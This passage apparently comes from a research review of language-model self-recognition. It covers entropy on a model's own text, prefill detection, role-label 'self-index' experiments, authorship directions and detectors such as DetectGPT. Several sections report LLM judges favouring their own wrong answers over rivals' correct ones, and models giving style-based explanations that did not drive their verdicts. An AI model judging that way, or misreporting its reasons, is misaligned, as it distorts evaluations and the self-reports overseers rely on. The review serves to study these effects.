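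Llama also wrote text in one of eight personas and read it in the same one or a different one. Entropy was lower when the personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The effect of matching is weaker evidence of self-recognition, since a model told to be a scientist would presumably find text in a pirate's voice unexpected, whoever wrote it.

### How surprise affects entropy

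Asvin G. and Lindsey suspected that a model becomes more confident when its predictions have been coming true. To test this, they added a single token to a fixed text and measured how the model's output entropy changed. They tried tokens ranging from the most likely to the quite unlikely, which varied the surprise while keeping the preceding text the same.

If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprise, the results roughly fit a straight line:

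(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, or how much more surprising the token was than expected. Entropy is the right baseline because it equals the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. The slope a is how strongly entropy changes with excess surprise, and β is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

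The table shows how this works with invented values. Entropy starts at 0.8 nats and a is 0.2.

| Surprise of the token | Relative excess surprise | Entropy afterwards if β = 0 | Entropy afterwards if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

The slope was similar for the post-trained Llama in a chat, the same model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages. β was close to zero for web pages in both models and strongly negative in chats. So in a chat, the model became more confident even when the token was no more predictable than expected. However, the chat measurements all came from the very start of a reply, where the first word may determine much of what follows, so they cannot show that β is negative throughout.

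The slope could explain the five-model result without a model identifying the author, because the model would only need to track how well it was predicting. When a model reads text drawn from its own probabilities, excess surprise averages zero. When it reads another model's text, its surprise usually exceeds its entropy, as it did for both readers in the example with A and B, and this excess raises its entropy.

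That explanation is incomplete, though. The slope was about as steep in the base model, so the base model should also have had lower entropy on its own text, but OLMo's base version did not. Asvin G. and Lindsey write that they have not identified the full mechanism.

They did show that surprise affects entropy inside the model, rather than merely accompanying it. They averaged the network's internal activity after tokens at each level of surprise. Then, without changing the text, they pushed the activity towards one of these averages, a technique called steering. Steering towards high surprise raised the model's output entropy, and steering towards low surprise reduced it.

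The same method had almost no effect with the internal representation of entropy itself. Steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web pages. The model's internal activity contains information about both surprise and entropy, but apparently only the representation of surprise has much effect on its confidence.

### Prefilled answers and what the model reports

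A model's own words can also raise its entropy if they appear where it would not have written them. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of requests, each with an open version, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". When they sampled 50 answers to each open request, the post-trained Llama repeated the same few topics far more than the base model did. The post-trained model seemed to settle on a topic before writing its first word.

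They then took the opening of the model's answer to the specific request, "Haggis is", and used it as a prefill for both requests. The words were the same in each case, but only the open request left the model free to have planned something else. The post-trained model's continuation had higher entropy after the open request in all eight pairs, while the base model showed the reverse. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the post-trained model, but its graph and abstract agree on this one.)

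The researchers next asked the model directly whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They told it the chance of this was 50% and asked it to answer the request before giving a verdict. It reliably detected short prefills in five of the eight topics.

To find out how, they altered the numbers the model had stored for the request. A model stores these numbers, called keys and values, for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for one request with those for its partner, leaving the visible text unchanged.

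- When the model had freely chosen a food, they inserted the stored numbers for the haggis request. It now reported that its answer had been prefilled, although it had not. They produced this error in all eight topics, although the timing of the replacement mattered in some.
- When they had prefilled the answer with haggis, they inserted the same numbers, so that haggis matched the request. The probability of the correct verdict, "prefilled", had been between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

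The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with its stored plan only when it has to report.

Finally, they split the effect of the replacement into changes along the internal directions that represent surprise and entropy, and all other changes. The surprise and entropy changes alone left the verdict unchanged, while the other changes reproduced the full effect. The model's report that an answer was prefilled therefore relies on a different pathway from the surprise signal that affects its entropy.

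This is the most important result in the paper for anyone designing a test of self-recognition. A model could fail to identify its own text when asked and still have lower entropy on it, or the other way round, and neither outcome would invalidate the other. The result may also explain an earlier finding that Asvin G. and Lindsey cite, that perplexity poorly predicted which texts Llama 3 8B claimed to have written.

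But the evidence for separate routes comes from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, and a few topics. The verdict is also about whether an answer matches a plan, which is different from who wrote it. "Haggis is" was the model's own wording, yet the model still reported a prefill. When a user quotes a text from another conversation and asks who wrote it, the model may have no plan to compare it with.

The model's explanations of its verdicts don't help much either. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and said that the opening was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The replacements reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so style cannot have determined those verdicts.

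### Whether familiarity is enough to explain the results

Horowitz's critics argued that dogs might respond to how familiar an odour is rather than to whose it is. Similarly, a language model might respond to a text's low perplexity rather than recognise the text as its own. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in work on whether models acting as judges prefer their own text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' judgments with people's votes on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 had the strongest bias towards its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

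The researchers then calculated the perplexity of each answer for six of the judges. Most of these judges favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar, not because they wrote it.

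Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the analysis leaves out the model with the clearest self-preference. Four models favoured low perplexity more strongly than people did, but one of them, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly undervalued its own answers. If familiarity were the only cause, it should have overvalued them.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the explanation by comparing answers of similar perplexity. Their judges decided whether an answer met specific criteria, such as whether a program would pass a particular test. They measured how often each judge passed answers that had failed, then divided the rate for its own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

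For nine judges, they sorted all the answers into four groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio in each group. They also asked the judges which answers were their own. The table gives the ratio for the lowest-perplexity group, for the judges' own answers that they recognised, and for their own answers that they did not.

| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity group (95% interval) | Own answers recognised | Own answers not recognised |
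|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On programming, the judges still favoured their own answers when the others were also highly predictable, so perplexity does not seem to fully explain the preference. On the other two benchmarks, little or no preference remained among highly predictable answers. The higher-perplexity groups contained too few of the judges' own answers for a useful comparison.

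Even the programming result is uncertain. Each group covers a quarter of all the answers, so a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others within the lowest group. Recognition also may not have caused the large difference in leniency between recognised and unrecognised programs. Models tend to claim text as their own when they think it is good, and a judge that thinks a faulty program is good will also tend to pass it.

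Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a more precise measure of predictability, but studied a judge's preference for models in its own family rather than for itself. Answers from those models would correspond to the housemate's urine in the dog experiment. Judges from four families made 9,312 comparisons, and no judge saw its own answers. Answers from a judge's own family had an average surprise of 0.69 nats per token, compared with 1.38 for other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

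After Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality, style and length, a judge's odds of favouring an answer were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's own model family. When they also controlled for predictability, this fell to about 12%, which was still statistically significant. They warn against treating the drop as the share of the preference that familiarity causes, because whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge may also lead the judge to rate it highly. They measured predictability only over the first 400 characters, so some of the remaining preference could come from familiarity with the rest of the answer.

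The same objection applies to the lower entropy that models have on their own text, and the steering experiment makes the objection more plausible by showing that low surprise can produce low entropy. A better test would compare a model's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other text that is equally predictable to the model, token by token. If its entropy were still lower on its own text, predictability could not be the reason.

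## Role labels and internal representations of ownership

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's own writing and the assistant label each lower the model's output entropy. A model that relies on the label to judge whether a text is its own will identify as its own any text an experimenter puts under that label. If it relies on the writing, it should recognise its text even in somebody else's message.

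### The same text under three labels

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the role label by giving 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, the same texts as assistant, user and system messages. The texts were 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. None contained "I", "you" or an instruction.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal states. Li and colleagues treated each list as a point in space and measured how far the point moved when only the label changed. For the assistant label, they calculated

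R = (distance between the user and system versions) / (average distance from the assistant version to the other two)

and they calculated the equivalent ratio for the other two labels. Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each of them. The ratio is then 2/10, or 0.2, for the assistant label and 10/6, or about 1.7, for the user label. A low ratio means that the version with that label stands apart from the others.

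A layer counted as setting assistant messages apart if the assistant label had the lowest ratio in at least 80% of the 75 texts reserved for testing. Li and colleagues said a model had a "self-index" if any layer beyond the first third of the network met this threshold. Thirteen of the 25 models had one.

The researchers also asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. They counted a model as recognising assistant messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those messages than for user or system messages.

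| | Recognises assistant messages | Does not recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 models | 6 models |
| Has no self-index | 0 models | 12 models |

If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven recognising models would be among the 13 with a self-index would be 0.004. This is the number of ways to choose seven models from 13 (1,716) divided by the number of ways to choose seven from 25 (480,700). The calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are gpt-oss models from OpenAI and two are from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 series, so 0.004 is probably too low. The result also depends on the 80% threshold. At 70%, three more models have a self-index and the probability rises to 0.024, although every model that recognises assistant messages still has one.

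The ten-point margin is a lenient criterion. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of assistant messages and none of the others. EXAONE 4.0.1 32B also counts as recognising assistant messages, although it answered "you" for only 17% of them, compared with 5% of system messages and 3% of user messages.

Conversations rarely open with an assistant message, so Li and colleagues repeated the test in 17 models using messages that replied to a user's request. Five models recognised the assistant messages, and all five had a self-index.

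The label also affected the models when they weren't asked a question. Li and colleagues compared each model's next-token probabilities throughout a text. In the models that recognised assistant messages, changing an outside label to the assistant label typically altered these probabilities about five times as much as switching between the user and system labels. In the models with no self-index, the change to the assistant label had only about half as much effect as the user–system switch. Surprise and entropy can therefore differ between identical texts because of their labels alone.

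Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, do not, so the architecture alone does not produce one. Li and colleagues suspect that a self-index forms when developers train models as agents, which have to keep their own records apart from everything else they read. They have not tested this, and the chat templates offer another possible explanation. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages, while the other two templates add nothing. When the researchers left this block out, Qwen3.8-27B still met the criterion for a self-index with reasoning, but no longer met it without reasoning.

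### Decodable information and information the model uses

Six of the models had a self-index but could not identify who wrote the message. The role label had a detectable effect on their internal states, but the models did not use it to answer the question.

In a simplified example, a model's internal state has only two numbers. A message produces the state (3, 1) under the assistant label and (−3, 1) under the user label, so a researcher can always identify the label from the first number. The model computes its answer by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results.

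| Weights | Assistant label | User label | Does the answer depend on the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
| (1, 0) | 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3 | 1 × (−3) + 0 × 1 = −3 | Yes |

The label is decodable in both rows, meaning that someone with access to the state can work it out, but the model uses it only in the second. To find out which row describes the model, the researcher has to change the first number and see whether the answer changes, because examining the state alone won't show whether the model uses the label.

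Li and colleagues made changes of this kind in six of the models that recognised assistant messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. (The imaginary state has one such direction, its first number.) They then made two edits:

- **Removal:** they ran the model on the user version and recorded its position along the eight directions. They then ran it on the assistant version and substituted the recorded positions, leaving the rest of the state alone. In the example, this would turn (3, 1) into (−3, 1).
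- **Installation:** they did the reverse, giving a user message the positions recorded from the assistant version.

The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edits, and how much of the gap between the two labels each edit closed.

| Model | "You", assistant message | "You", user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
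| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

A figure above 100% means the edit overshot. After removal, for instance, MiMo claimed assistant messages less often than unedited user messages.

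Removal worked in every model, while installation ranged from complete success to almost none. Neither edit seems to have worked by damaging the model, since after either one every model still gave the last number in the message and the product of two other numbers correctly at least 93% of the time. Edits along eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points. The smallest effect of the real removal edit was only slightly larger, at 17 points, but most of the real effects were far larger.

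### A game in which nobody asks who wrote the message

A model might use its self-index only to answer questions about authorship. Li and colleagues therefore designed a number-guessing game in which authorship matters but nobody mentions it. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. One of them then writes a message claiming the role of setter. If this message has the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it has the user label, the model should guess.

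MiMo and EXAONE played the setter under both labels, so the researchers did not edit them. The other models always chose the right role before the edits. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often they played the setter. Where there are two figures, they come from two versions of the rules that differ by one sentence.

| Model | Removal, assistant message | Installation, user message |
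|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0 and 0 | +5 and +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41 and −4 | 0 and 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 and −36 | +56 and +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 and 0 | +52 and +66 |

No edit changed a model's role in the wrong direction, and random edits had almost no effect. The gpt-oss models use the same information to choose a role and to say who wrote a message. The results for Qwen are much weaker. When Qwen ran without reasoning, removal stopped it from claiming assistant messages but never changed its role in the game. It must have had another way to work out its role, perhaps from the label, since the edits left the label's tokens untouched.

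### Ownership by label

The researchers prepared all the texts given to the models, so a model's "own" message in this study is one with the assistant label. The equivalent in Horowitz's work would be to write a dog's name on a tin regardless of whose odour it held.

Li and colleagues compare the self-index to the way animals tag signals they produce themselves. A singing cricket, for example, suppresses its response to its own chirps. The cricket's tag comes from singing, but a chat template adds the assistant label whether or not the model wrote the message. The comparison is therefore a poor one for self-recognition, which depends on whether the signal came from the subject.

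The models may be relying on other formatting rather than the word "assistant". For all seven models that recognised assistant messages in the main test, the template adds something else to those messages, such as an empty reasoning block for Qwen3.8-27B. Removing this block lowered Qwen's probability of answering "you" from 0.79 to 0.10 when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it still attributed 63% of the messages to itself. Hiding the equivalent tokens from the gpt-oss models had less effect. The share of messages they attributed to themselves fell from 77% to 61% for the smaller model and from 97% to 94% for the larger one. The extra formatting isn't always necessary, because Gemma 4 31B's template adds none and the model still recognised assistant messages that answered a request.

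Neutral descriptions of ledger pages give a model little to go on except the label. Style can matter more in other texts. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can follow a text's style even when the label contradicts it.

### An authorship direction in Llama 3

To isolate the effect of the writing, a researcher has to keep the role label the same and change the author. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this with conversations in which the assistant's turns were written either by the post-trained model reading them or by a small Qwen model. The directions along which the reader's internal states encoded surprise and entropy were almost unrelated in the two cases, although the conversations had the same format. The writing alone can therefore change a model's internal states considerably. However,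 the only other author was a much smaller model, whose text presumably differed in quality as well as style.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, had earlier looked for a direction that represents authorship itself. They first checked whether Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text. When they showed the model one text at a time, they compared the probability of "yes" for its own text with the probability for human-written text, so a general tendency to answer "no" could not lower the score. The post-trained model was right 57–66% of the time on three of the four datasets and near chance on the fourth. The base model was near chance on all four.

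The model relied partly on length when choosing between two texts. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own texts from human ones, but mostly not from those of other models.

They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for its own texts and for human ones, using 290 pairs of texts that it had judged correctly. They subtracted from this difference anything connected with merely answering "yes", "A" or "I", and tested the resulting direction in three ways.

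- They added it to the model's internal states, or subtracted it, while the model answered. At the right strength and layer, the model claimed or denied practically every text, whoever had written it.
- They removed it from the state that produced the answer. The model's claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, while its answers to unrelated questions did not change.
- They added it only to the tokens of the text under judgment and left the answer alone, which they call "colouring" the text. This also changed the model's verdicts, even when it had to choose between two texts and never had to say "I wrote this".

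These experiments show that the model uses the direction when it claims to have written a text, but they do not show that the direction represents actual authorship. Removing the direction reduced false claims as well as true ones. The texts furthest along it were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. This is what one would expect if the direction represented "sounds like a helpful assistant", which would also explain why the model had difficulty distinguishing its own text from that of other assistants.

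When the researchers removed the direction from the tokens of a text, the model became less confident of the correct author in 53–58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the removal had no effect. The model's ability to identify its own text therefore depends only slightly on this direction. The base model's states also lay further along the direction for self-written texts, so the information could be decoded from them, but the model did not use it in its answers.

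### Whose recognition does a classifier show?

A model that often misjudges whether a single text is its own may lack information about the text's authorship, or it may have the information and not use it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Cognitive Surgery*. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8% accuracy respectively. However, the models' internal states differed clearly between their own texts and those written by people or other models.

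Zhou and colleagues tried to make the models express this difference:

1. They ran the model on texts whose authors they knew and recorded its state at the last token.
2. For the model's own texts and for the others, they found the 64 directions that best captured the recorded states.
3. Given a new text, they measured how strongly the model's state lay along each set of directions, and assigned the text to the group with the stronger match.
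4. They pushed the state towards the token for the corresponding answer until the model gave that answer.

Average accuracy rose to 83.3%, 66.2% and 88.0%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening the models' latent awareness of their own text. But the first three steps amount to a classifier that the researchers fitted using the correct answers, and the fourth makes the model output the classifier's answer. The model would have output that answer even if the classifier had relied on the number of commas. The improved scores therefore measure how well the researchers could identify the author from the model's internal states, not whether the model could do so itself.

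The scores also depended on who wrote the other texts. For Qwen3-8B, the procedure was right 99.5% of the time when the other texts came from people, 73.5% when they came from the DeepSeek model, and 65.7% when they came from Llama. Comparisons with other models matter more for self-recognition, since people's writing differs from every model's.

The same problem is clearer in *LLM Self-Recognition*. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder asked four models to summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences. They averaged each model's internal states at one layer across each summary, and trained a simple classifier on these averages to distinguish the model's summaries from the BBC's. They compared the classifier with perplexity, assuming that a model's own summaries should be more predictable to it.

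The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranks correctly. Each pair has one summary by the model and one by a person, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Classifier, with article | Perplexity, with article | Classifier, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
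| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

When the models were given the article and instructions, perplexity was almost as good as the classifier. Without them, it was useless for the Llama models and misleading for Ministral, which assigned lower perplexity to the human summary in about two pairs out of three. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that Ministral's training data included some of the BBC's text. This result does not contradict the rule that a text has lower perplexity under the model that wrote it than under another model. The rule does not predict which of two texts will have lower perplexity under the same model, and here the model also lacked the prompt that produced the summary.

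The classifier's near-perfect scores do not show self-recognition either. The researchers had trained it on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states. When they replaced Llama's summaries with Ministral's, its accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 98.0% on Llama's own. It had learned to distinguish machine summaries from human ones, not to identify Llama's in particular. Similarly, a dog that can distinguish its own urine from a cat's may not be able to distinguish it from another dog's.

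The Ministral classifier was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 81% on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, so it must have relied partly on something more typical of Ministral. That may have been length, since Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens and Llama's averaged 31. In a separate check, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers matched human and machine summaries for length and removed punctuation and capital letters. But that check only compared models with people, so it doesn't rule out length as a cue for telling Ministral from Llama.

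In another experiment in the study, Ardoin and colleagues added one of two random patterns to Llama 3.1 8B's internal states while it wrote. When an unaltered copy of the model read the text, a trained classifier could identify from the copy's internal states which pattern had been added 99.1% of the time. Comparing the states directly with the two patterns, without any training, gave the right answer for 84.6% of texts. When a model with a different architecture wrote the text, the classifier did little better than chance. A text can therefore preserve a trace of its writer's internal activity that reappears when a copy of the same network reads it. The researchers did not test whether the model itself could use this trace.

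Finding information about authorship in a model's internal states is not especially remarkable. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions on German texts by people and by AI. Classifiers using the models' internal states separated the two groups well, but so did classifiers that only counted words and pairs of words. The wording itself contained the information, so any internal state that preserved enough of the wording would contain it too.

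In their answers, however, the models often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts. A tendency to answer "human" cannot explain this, because it would affect both groups of texts equally. In a pilot study, the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed, identifying at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written with any version of the question. Reluctance to claim authorship cannot be the reason, because they were asked only whether a person or an AI had written the message.

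Laubrock then fine-tuned one of the base models on ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The extra examples improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, while its internal representation of the texts changed little. A small amount of training can thus determine whether a model's answers agree with the information inside it, are unrelated to it or contradict it. High classifier accuracy can't be used to tell which of these is happening.

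### Checking a word against an earlier state

A model may also have a record of what it was about to write. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the entropy study, tested this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

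The label cannot explain this answer, because "bread" appeared in the assistant's reply. Style is also an unlikely explanation, because a single ordinary word carries so little of it. Lindsey suspected that the model was comparing the word with its earlier internal states, so he altered those states. He recorded the model's activity as it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the result to the model's states as it processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. With this change, Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional more often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

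He repeated this with 50 combinations of sentences and words. As a control, he inserted the pattern for an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and found that the matching word's effect was distinct. When he inserted the right pattern after the prefilled word instead of before it, the model did not become as likely to accept the word, which shows that the pattern did not simply make the model more likely to agree with anything about bread. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and appeared to some degree in several other Claude models.

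The experiment is good evidence that the model uses earlier internal states, but these need not be a stored intention. Adding the pattern for bread may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply. Lindsey allows for a range of mechanisms, from recomputing what the model would have said to looking up the word it had predicted. The finding agrees with the haggis experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, in which replacing the stored numbers for a request reversed the model's judgement of whether someone had prefilled its answer. The two experiments made quite different edits to models from different developers, and both suggest that a model can reject a word as not its own because the word doesn't fit what came before.

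Longer prefills give a model more evidence about whether it wrote the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models distinguish their past output from inserted or edited text better than chance, including in realistic transcripts of agents at work. But they may rely on superficial cues, such as style, formatting, or whether the task in the transcript succeeded.

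## What changes when a model's own text is altered

The most important sample in Horowitz's experiment was the dog's own urine with an odour added. For a language model, the closest counterpart is its own text with the style changed but the meaning kept. An experimenter can swap a few words for synonyms, have another model rewrite the text, or remove the comments from a program.

Most researchers who have altered a model's own text had a different aim from Horowitz. She tested whether dogs investigated their own urine more when it had an added odour, which is a sign of self-recognition only if the dog still knows the urine is its own. These researchers test whether the alteration stops a model from recognising its text, usually because they want models that judge other models' work to stop favouring their own. A dog mistaking its marked urine for a stranger's would undermine Horowitz's conclusion,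 but the equivalent mistake by a model is the result these researchers hope for. Their experiments are good at showing which features of a text a model relies on, but less informative about whether a model responds more to a change in its own text than to a change in someone else's.

### Why an edit disturbs a model's own text more

When a model writes, it mostly produces words to which it assigns high probability. If someone replaces a few of them with other words that fit, the model will usually assign the new words a lower probability. A person's words were not selected this way, so replacing them may make the text either more or less probable under the model. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to detect machine-written text.

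Mitchell and colleagues picture a landscape in which height stands for log-probability. A model's own text tends to sit near the top of a hill, where small steps in most directions lead down. Human text has no such tendency. They call this property probability curvature, and estimate it with

d(x) = log p(x) − average log p(edited x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. To produce the edited versions, they blank out pairs of words until 15% of the text is missing, and a second model fills the gaps. They repeat this up to 100 times for each text. A follow-up, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), sums up the procedure as perturb, score and compare.

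Here is an invented example with three edited versions of each text, using log-probabilities averaged over the tokens.

| Text | Original | Edited versions | Average of edited versions | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | −2.0 | −2.2, −2.5, −2.2 | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| Written by a person | −2.9 | −2.7, −3.1, −2.9 | −2.9 | 0 |

In tests with GPT-Neo 2.7B, a threshold slightly below 0.1 separated the model's text from human text on several kinds of material.

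The average log-probability is the average surprise with its sign reversed, so d is the extra surprise the edits cause. In the dog experiment, the equivalent would be Self-Modified minus Self. Mitchell and colleagues also measured d for text the model did not write, which gave them the comparison Horowitz lacked.

The method worked well on the models of the time. Given pairs of news articles, one by the model GPT-NeoX and one by a person, it correctly identified the model's article in 95% of pairs, compared with 81% for the best earlier method that needed no training. It worked best when the model that calculated the probabilities had also written the text, so the effect is at least partly specific to the author.

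However, a high d is not evidence that the model recognises anything. The two simple models from the discussion of surprise choose between the same two words, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 (model A) and 0.4 and 0.6 (model B). If an editor replaces words by tossing a coin, A's average surprise at the replaced words rises from 0.61 to 0.78 if A wrote the text, and falls from 0.87 to 0.78 if B did. A therefore shows the predicted effect, although it has no memory and no information about who wrote the text. Any program that predicts words should show a larger rise in surprise when its own text is edited, so a test of self-recognition has to look for something beyond this effect.

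Output entropy does not have this built-in bias, but it did not reliably indicate authorship in the same study. The models' entropy was slightly higher on machine text than on human text for news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, but lower for stories. These were base models, so the result fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that lower entropy on a model's own text appears only after post-training.

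Newer models' text is still unusually predictable. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used small, old models to measure the perplexity of answers by ChatGPT and Mistral 7B, and ranked machine and human answers correctly about 91% of the time. The small models had not written these answers, so machine text is apparently easy for other models to predict too. Comparing a model's own text only with human text is therefore as misleading here as it was for the trained classifiers. Researchers are still developing detectors of this kind, as in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026).

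### Replacing two words in a judge's answer

If a model's predictions are sensitive to small edits of its own text, its judgments might be too. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) took this idea from DetectGPT and tested it on five judge models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

The models first answered multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging about 4,200 words, choosing one of four options and giving a short reason. The judges then compared pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng discarded decisions that changed with the order and kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. This let them identify harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

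The three larger judges were more accurate overall but did much worse when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than the other models' 73% of the time, but the true figure was 66%. In the harmful cases, the judges' preference for an answer correlated with their labelling it as their own (r = 0.63).

Mahbub and Feng then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms, avoiding common function words and words from the question. After this change, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The table gives the figures for four additional judges. Its middle column covers only cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

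| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | Recognised its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges became fairer because they recognised themselves less. The figures for Mistral do not fit this well. Even before the edit, it hardly ever identified its own answer, yet it preferred its own wrong answers nearly three times out of four. Its judgments also improved the most after the edit.

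The edits may simply have made the judges less consistent. When a judge is right only 27% of the time, added randomness moves its accuracy towards 50%, which looks like an improvement. This can't explain the result for GLM, whose accuracy started above 50% and moved further from it, but it could account for part of the change in the other judges.

The edits might also have made the answers worse. As a control, Mahbub and Feng showed the same original and edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Every judge's preferences shifted more when the edited answer was its own than when it had written neither. They also paid 30 people to compare the original and edited versions of 500 answers, with five people judging each answer, and the raters detected no difference in quality.

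This control is the closest any of these studies comes to the sample missing from the dog experiment. The same alteration has a larger effect on the subject's response to its own text than on its response to someone else's. However, the effect is a loss of preference, whereas Horowitz measured a gain in interest.

The result could still occur without recognition. The curvature described in DetectGPT implies that two unexpected words will raise a text's perplexity for a judge more if the judge wrote the original. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text that has low perplexity for them. Together, these effects would make a judge rate its own edited answer lower than a third party would, even if it could not tell who wrote the answer. Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, so their data cannot rule this out.

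When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's own answer was right, the edits raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 had become better at rejecting its wrong answers, so it must have become worse at accepting its right ones.

### When style no longer separates the answers

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. They expected this to help more than changing two words, because it would remove the difference in style altogether. Instead, the judges became better at picking out their original answer, and their harmful self-preference increased.

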